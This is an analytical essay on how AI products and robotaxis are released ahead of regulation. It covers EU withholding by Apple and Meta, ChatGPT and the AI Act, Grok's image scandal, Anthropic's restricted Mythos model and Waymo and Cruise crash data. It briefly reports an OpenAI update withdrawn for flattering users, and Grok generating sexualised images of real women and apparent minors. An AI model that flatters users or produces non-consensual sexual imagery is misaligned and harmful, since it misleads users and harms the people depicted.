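In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its image-reading models from the EU because of the difficulty of training them on Europeans' data under the GDPR. It still planned to release them in Britain, which has almost the same data law, so the text of the law alone does not explain the decision. Meta said that British regulators had left it with less uncertainty. This is consistent with legal caution, but also with a campaign to influence EU regulation, and the comparison with Britain alone cannot distinguish between the two.

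In Japan, a new law led Apple to let iPhone owners replace Siri on the side button with another assistant, such as Gemini or Alexa, BGR reported. So Apple will open part of the phone to competitors when it has to. But the change only lets users call up a rival assistant, without letting it read messages or act in other apps, which are the abilities Apple says worry it.

Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU, so Apple evidently had the servers, the privacy paperwork and at least one language ready, and a lack of these doesn't explain its exclusion from iPhones there. The obvious difference is that the DMA covers the iPhone and not the Mac, so the law is very probably the reason. The Mac release also weakens Apple's security argument because, as Pixel Envy points out, the Mac is a fairly unrestricted system that can already run outside assistants. Apple could answer that people keep more private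 information on their phones and that attackers would have far more iPhones to target.

It is less clear whether Apple was unable to open Siri AI in time or unwilling to try. Apple has trouble finishing Siri on schedule even without regulators involved, and in May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the assistant's late arrival. But Apple said that none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors, according to a Numerama report cited by Pixel Envy. A company that only needed more time would normally have engineers working on the problem. Apple may have been reluctant to spend months building something the Commission could reject, though it could have built a prototype and shown it to officials.

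The evidence for pressure is mostly the publicity Apple gave the European delay. Apple used part of the keynote at its June conference to explain the delay and held press briefings on it, according to an article from The Verge reproduced on techyes. Siri AI was also missing in China for regulatory reasons, which Apple mentioned in a one-sentence footnote. Apple evidently expected public complaints to work better in Brussels than in Beijing, where complaining could also be dangerous for the company. Joswiak denied that the delay was meant to punish the EU for the DMA, Gadget Hacks reported, citing The Verge.

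In September 2025, Apple recommended repealing and replacing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in its submission to the European Commission's review of the law (Apple, 2025). In a public statement that month, it told its European customers that the DMA was forcing "concerning changes" to its products (Apple, 2025). These documents show that Apple used delayed features as an argument against the DMA, but not that it delayed any feature in order to make that argument.

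Future events could help distinguish between the explanations. If Apple launches Siri AI in the EU with an intermediary that rivals can use, and the DMA is unchanged, it was probably short of time or waiting for guidance. If it launches soon after the EU weakens Article 6(7), without having built anything new, the law was the obstacle and Apple had a good reason to hold out. If the Commission accepted a technical design and Apple still refused to launch, neither caution nor engineering would explain much of the refusal.

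### Did withholding change any rule?

The Digital Markets Act has not changed in the way Apple wanted. The Commission had to complete its first review of the law by 3 May 2026, five weeks before Apple announced that Siri AI would be missing in the EU, which suggests that the announcement was not meant to influence the review. Apple did cite earlier delays in its submission, but the law was not repealed. In August the Commission's public answers still described Article 6(7) as binding on Apple. *Apple goes on the legal offensive against EU Digital Markets Act* (Gallagher, 2025) reported that Apple was also challenging the law in the EU's General Court, which can strike down an obligation regardless of consumer frustration.

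The Commission has been more flexible elsewhere. In September 2026 the Coalition for App Fairness' *Apple's New EU App Store Terms Still Fail the DMA* set out objections from a group of app developers and consumer organisations to the Commission's apparent acceptance of the terms. That dispute concerns fees and had already led to the €500 million fine, so there is little reason to connect it with Siri AI. Meta escaped part of the law by changing a product to take advantage of the existing rules. It removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and in April 2025 the Commission took Marketplace off the list of regulated services because it had fewer than 10,000 business users a year, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

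The EU postponed part of its AI Act. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to start them on 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

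Companies had not blamed the postponed duties for withholding their products. Google and Meta had problems with data protection, and Apple with the DMA. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are the part of the law that applies most directly to the makers of models like Llama and Gemini, and they began on schedule in August 2025. If withheld products had led the EU to relax the AI Act, these would have been the obvious duties to delay.

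A simpler explanation for the postponement is that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies also lobbied openly. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Most of those companies were AI customers or industrial manufacturers, and they had not withheld anything from Europe. Regnier replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four and a half months later.

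Trade pressure was another possible influence on the postponement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen answered in September that Europe would set its own regulations, and the Commission calls any change to its digital laws under trade pressure a red line. Two months later it proposed the postponement. The threats may have made officials keener on a delay, but American complaints focused on the DMA and digital taxes, which the EU did not relax in response. It seems unlikely that trade pressure would have worked mainly on a law the Americans complained about less.

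Withholding products has most plausibly had some influence on the EU's data rules. On 19 September 2024, Meta and dozens of other companies and researchers published a letter warning that Europe was missing out on open models and models that handle images as well as text. Six days later, Meta released Llama 3.2 with its EU exclusion. That December, Europe's data protection authorities jointly accepted that a company may train AI on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR.

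Many companies wanted the same clarification as Meta, and the Irish regulator had itself asked the European authorities for the joint opinion, so the sequence is weaker evidence of Meta's success than it looks. Meta kept the exclusion in Llama 4's licence in April 2025, four months after the opinion. Either the opinion did not give Meta enough certainty, or uncertainty about training data was never its only reason for the exclusion.

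## AI systems released before rules existed

Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones because the Digital Markets Act already applied to them. No comparable law applied to OpenAI when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The law journal MediaLaws noted soon afterwards that no European digital law covered general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can use for many different tasks.

### How a software release differs from a car launch

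Robotaxi companies launch in one city at a time because each city needs cars, depots and maps. OpenAI put ChatGPT on a website, and people in most countries could use it the same day. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. If a legislature takes a year to act, there may still be only a few hundred robotaxis, but a popular chatbot could already have users in every constituency.

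Unlike a robotaxi company in California, OpenAI needed no permit to launch ChatGPT. Systems like ChatGPT reached the European market without government checks, according to *AI strong consumer rights and protection needed* (2023), a statement by vzbv, Germany's consumer federation. Privacy and consumer law still applied, but regulators mostly enforce those laws after a product is released.

How a company releases a model determines whether it can withdraw it later. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can change the system for everybody at once. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because it flattered users too much. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A regulator could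 have ordered Meta to stop distributing the model, but it could not have deleted the copies on other people's computers.

The case for waiting before an irreversible launch is much stronger for published model weights than for a chatbot that its maker can switch off. However, Collingridge's dilemma suggests that even a chatbot gets harder to withdraw over time.

### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. Chatbots fitted this scheme badly because the same chatbot can write a poem or rank job applicants.

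During 2022, EU member states in the Council drafted duties for general-purpose AI that people might use for high-risk purposes, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, but ambassadors had settled the text in November, so the launch cannot have prompted it. The Council's commitment was fairly weak. Stibbe's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Generative AI* (2023) describes an earlier version that exempted general-purpose AI from most of the rules and left the Commission to decide later, after an impact assessment, which high-risk rules would apply.

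ChatGPT clearly affected the European Parliament. In February 2023, Commissioner Thierry Breton told Reuters that ChatGPT showed why Europe needed solid rules. By April, members were certain to include models like ChatGPT in the AI Act but had not worked out how, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, reported that Parliament adopted its text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

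The text introduced duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products run, regardless of the models' risk category. According to Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption*, developers would have had to assess and reduce a model's risks and register it in an EU database before releasing it. Linklaters had earlier written in *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* that the proposal seemed to have the clear political goal of regulating systems like ChatGPT.

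| Text | Date | Duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | April 2021 | None written for it |
| Council's position | December 2022 | Some high-risk rules, with the details left to the Commission |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Risk assessment and registration for every foundation model |
| Final law | Agreed December 2023, in force August 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, and safety duties for the most powerful |

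Companies and some governments then worked to narrow the duties. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, *Time* reported in June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them. France and Germany each had a domestic company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies wanted lighter rules.

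The final law was a compromise. Most developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, which include testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 was above this threshold. The original ChatGPT prompted the rules, but its model was well below the threshold by the same estimates, so the heavier duties would not have applied to it.

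ChatGPT's launch still widened the law, because lobbying never returned it to the 2021 draft. However, a general-purpose system that fell under the Council's high-risk rules might have faced heavier duties than it does now, which OpenAI had been trying to avoid. The launch mainly changed the kind of rule, from duties that depend on how people might use a system to duties on the model itself.

OpenAI gained a little from releasing first, because the EU AI Act gives models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. But companies replace their models so often that few of the older ones will matter by then. There is no sign that OpenAI timed ChatGPT's launch with EU regulation in mind. The company called it a "research preview", and the demand reportedly surprised its staff.

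### Italy's order of March 2023

Italy acted faster than the EU by using the privacy law it already had. On 20 March 2023 a data breach affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

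Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. It also found that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, though the service was meant for those over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024). OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the authority's decision disproportionate.

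On 11 April the authority set conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data for training and given Europeans, with or without accounts, a form to object to that use. It also asked Italian users to confirm their age.

OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or remove the data it had already learned from. ChatGPT still made false statements about people. OpenAI said it could not reliably correct these and offered to delete the information instead. The age check relied on users' honesty, so a twelve-year-old could still get in by lying about their age. OpenAI also continued to train on personal data, citing a legitimate interest in doing so.

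Italy's regulator quickly got the changes that OpenAI could make without altering the model, but the dispute about the model itself took much longer. In November 2024 the regulator decided that OpenAI had broken the law, fined it €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period and that it would appeal. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, though the national authorities set up a joint task force on it two weeks after Italy's order.

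### Grok's image tool

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking it to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared to be wearing very little. *Musk's Grok blocked by Indonesia, Malaysia over sexualized images in world first* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the results included sexualised pictures of women and minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

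Most of the people harmed had not used Grok. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can avoid it, but a woman whose photograph is on X cannot stop a stranger from giving the photograph to Grok.

On 8 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, according to *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (Nangoy, 2026). Indonesia blocked Grok two days later and Malaysia the day after that. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Nightly's *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok* reported that Malaysia's regulator had already demanded stronger safeguards, and that X and xAI had answered mainly by pointing to their system for user complaints. That system can help only after someone has made an image and probably posted it.

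X announced further limits on 14 January, hours after California's attorney general opened an investigation. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users (Storyboard18, *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*). It also said it would geoblock the creation of images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever this was illegal (Legendre and Chopra, 2026, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*).

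A geographic limit of this kind protects people unevenly. If Grok checks where the user is, a man in a country with no such law can still make a picture of a woman in a country that forbids it. A man in her country could do the same by using a virtual private network. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in early February still got sexualised pictures of people after telling it that those people did not consent.

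The scandal seems to have sped up laws that were already on their way. In 2025 Britain's Parliament made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after promising in January to do so. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone parts of the AI Act and to ban AI systems that make such images. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had not included the ban, so Grok is very likely a reason it was added.

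### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI has argued for releasing systems before rules exist, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and lets society decide what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". The alternative he had in mind was a company building ever stronger systems in private, then releasing a very powerful one to a public that had never used anything like it.

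The argument also depends on OpenAI's claim that laboratory testing cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so some problems are discovered only after release. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse between stages.

The AI Act is good evidence for part of this. For months before ChatGPT's release, programmers could pay to use models similar to the one behind it, but the European Parliament showed little urgency about them. Members acted once they and their voters had used a chatbot.

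A release can also make competitors hurry, as when Google rushed to answer ChatGPT with Bard. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising it less would reduce this effect. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, a document on its safety, and launched anyway. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two colleagues praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

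Competition also undermines the idea of releasing AI in small steps. If five companies each release a somewhat better model every five months, the public gets a new model every month on average, even though each company thinks it is moving slowly.

Lawmakers have adapted much more slowly. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4 and several stronger models. OpenAI also lobbied over what the duties should be. A company can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular draft, but it is then less convincing when it cites the rules that followed a launch as a benefit of launching.

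Altman's argument is weakest when the stakes are high. If the first release of a model could let criminals hack into hospitals, society would learn about the danger through the harm it caused.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not make it generally available. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it withheld the model because of the large increase in capabilities. It instead offered access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

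After a month, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found with Anthropic's previous model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*. The same article quoted a specialist who called Anthropic's warnings hype. Warning that a product is dangerously capable is good advertising, but Mozilla's repairs are hard to explain as marketing.

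Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company already had models of this class in February but released them generally only in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He estimated that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). The model was also expensive, at $125 per million output tokens (pieces of words), so Anthropic may not have had the computing capacity to serve everyone anyway.

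Officials reacted to Mythos within weeks, though the public could not use it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the model prompted the Trump administration to speed up its work on AI and cybersecurity, and that the White House chief of staff met Amodei in April. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), President Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June cut the proposed period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

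Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards for general use, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted groups. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*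 (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases.

OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, then launched it more widely after officials approved in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The center leans left, but *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also describes the result as an unofficial licensing regime.

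The limited release in April led to a voluntary scheme, whereas compulsory controls came within days of the general release in June. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts since February, which may explain the harshness of the controls better than the release does. The contrast may therefore be weak evidence that holding a model back earns a company gentler treatment. Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that Amodei was reaping what he had sown, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

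Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, objected that the limited release gave access to about forty companies and left out many others with vulnerable systems, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, from his office. When a company limits a model's release for safety, it also chooses who can use the model to protect their systems.

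*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would write the administration's current practice into law by requiring approval before release. Mythos probably helped to bring these bills about, but legislators also had another reason to act, because AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that summer. The strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, much longer than the roughly four months for which Anthropic had held its models back.

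## What deployment shows the public: safety records, accidents and opinion

OpenAI argues for early release partly because people learn things from a working product that they can't learn from laboratory tests. Robotaxis are a good test of that claim because Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, and companies have had to report robotaxi crashes to the federal government since 2021.

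A company can find out on a closed track how its car reacts to a pedestrian, but not how many crashes the car will have per million miles on ordinary streets, what happens when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, or how passengers will behave. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

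### Who holds the data

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, requires companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The threshold is now closer to the one for ordinary drivers. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and enforce recalls, so it did not ask how many miles the cars drive.

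Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and only Waymo publishes enough of it. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules. Waymo would lose little under such rules because it already shares the data its rivals keep private.

The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read all operators' reports, covering 2,450 incidents, and compared the written accounts with the boxes the companies had ticked. In at least 18% of the crashes in which an airbag went off, the written account did not mention it. The companies had disclosed the airbag on the form, so this isn't concealment, but anyone who read only the descriptions would think the crashes were milder than they were.

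Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report even minor collisions. Since 1 July 2026, its police have also been able to cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must then report the details within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, according to Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

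### Waymo's crash rates

The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos.

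Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, on the same kinds of road, would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over that distance.

| Type of crash | Driverless Waymos | Compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 61% fewer | 41% to 74% fewer |
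| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% fewer | 60% to 94% fewer |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 91% fewer | 63% to 98% fewer |
| Waymo was hit from behind | 13 | 40% fewer | 65% fewer to 3% more |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% more | 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many |

The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, though Waymo had driven little there. The study was inconclusive on whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers around cyclists.

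Waymo publishes figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The reductions it cites in disputes, 82% for injury crashes and 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death, come from this record. The result for cyclists is clearer with more miles. Waymo counted 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, where it would have expected 65 from human drivers. It counted 15 collisions between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 instead of 169, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

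Waymo's staff did most of this work, and a company's choice of benchmark can greatly change the result. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes people don't report to the police. That correction explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference there presumably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

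Waymo's choice of benchmark seems fairer for a taxi service that works mostly in the city centre. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The lower benchmark would put the reduction at about 64%, which is still large.

Both studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but an error in them is unlikely to matter much. The reduction that Teoh and colleagues found would disappear only if the cars had driven as few as 16 million miles, rather than 50 million.

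### Why deaths take longer to measure

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 330,541 crashes with non-fatal injuries and 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1,490 injury crashes and 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. (These figures count each vehicle in a crash, so they are higher than the number of deaths per mile.) At those rates, human drivers would have been in about 74 injury crashes and one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo was in no fatal crashes, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

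By March 2026 Waymo had driven 220 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. Human drivers would be in about five over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would be in two or fewer about one time in seven.

The Waymo does not appear to have driven badly in either of the two crashes. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another of the cars. In the second, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck him. Both accounts come from City Journal, which favours legalising driverless cars. The crashes still belong in the count, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

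Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how it compared with human drivers on deaths. That looks about right. Human drivers would be in 22 fatal crashes over a billion miles, and if Waymo were no safer, it would have 11 or fewer less than 1% of the time. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace it would reach a billion at the end of 2029, but its fleet is growing, so it should get there sooner.

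Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to report on deaths separately. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it. That is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and tested only the conditions of a dry suburb.

### Objections to the figures

About half of the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of human ones, and the driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, and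 that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar 82%. This answer is fairly convincing for the overall result, but part of the reduction in injuries does come from cars driving empty.

Robotaxis also add traffic by driving empty. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymos in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Ubers and Lyfts in New York. If injury crashes per mile fall by 82% but each passenger mile takes 1.71 miles of driving, injury crashes per passenger mile fall by about 69% compared with driving one's own car. That benefit disappears for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train.

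Boing Boing (2025) relayed a Phoenix television station's complaint that Waymo's figures leave out crashes in which a confused Waymo makes two other cars collide but isn't touched itself. Waymo replies that police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This makes the comparison consistent, but regulators would still want to know about such crashes.

The federal data also omits most of the trouble that annoys cities. Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that safety advocates complain the data is incomplete. If a car blocks an intersection or delays an ambulance, as one did in Austin, but hits nothing, the company doesn't have to report a crash.

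Critics also want robotaxis compared with professional drivers, because the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, and a robotaxi replaces a professional driver more often than a drunk one. But there is little public data on taxi drivers' mileage and crashes, and a report that tried the comparison in New York was badly flawed.

### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, in central San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over, so it drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

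Cruise staff met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and the mayor's office the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff planned to play the whole video and let officials see for themselves, but their internet connection was poor and the video froze or played badly in some meetings. They did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. It received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise also gave journalists an account that blamed the human driver and left out what its own car did after stopping.

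On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service in every other city two days later. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in 2024 for crash reports that omitted the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

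The software fault alone might have led to a recall and a few months off the road. Brad Templeton, a former adviser to Google's self-driving project, thinks Cruise's dealings with regulators did it more harm than the crash, EVwire reported. Templeton has long favoured the technology, but his view has some support because misrepresentation was one of the DMV's reasons.

The utilities commission had approved Cruise's expansion 53 days before the accident. Deployment exposed the fault, but officials had to find it out for themselves. Crash data could not have warned them either, because Cruise released too little mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 38 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars in 2023, compared with 16 for Waymo. The difference would be alarming if the two fleets had driven equally far, but nobody outside the companies could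 easily check whether they had.

Waymo handled a later accident very differently. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that the company told NHTSA the same day and said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Cruise's example had by then made it fairly obvious that hiding an accident harms a company more than disclosing it. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo's service continued.

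### Stalled cars in San Francisco

San Francisco's fire chief complained in June 2023 that robotaxis had got in her crews' way dozens of times that year. The fire department had to keep its own list of these incidents because blocking a fire engine doesn't count as a crash.

A much larger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood still in intersections. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

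A small pilot would almost certainly have missed this. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. Eight test cars would get answers within seconds, but if 600 cars asked at once, the last would wait ten minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymos sat motionless in San Francisco's holiday traffic. Some stalled or ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). Uber blamed Waymo for the gridlock, but Uber is a competitor, and the cars may have been caught in the jam as much as they caused it. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's regulators for stricter oversight.

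On 28 July Representative Kevin Mullin, with Lurie beside him, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill would require companies to give emergency services a standard response plan, staff a hotline around the clock, and let officials draw a digital boundary to keep the cars out of a fire or crime scene. Waymo supported the bill, and the fire chief told ABC7 San Francisco that many of the measures were already in place in the city. The bill would therefore change little for Waymo, but a new company would have to put all of these measures in place.

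Mullin's earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act of 2025, would give the public more information by making companies publish incidents in which their cars stop unexpectedly or block emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department had to collect that information itself in 2023. The day after Mullin introduced his second bill, Axios described federal legislation on self-driving cars as stalled.

Deployment also shows whether a repair has worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said that the new software was fully in place, according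 to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Nobody was hurt, but passing a stopped school bus is a rare, very dangerous mistake that a low overall crash rate can hide.

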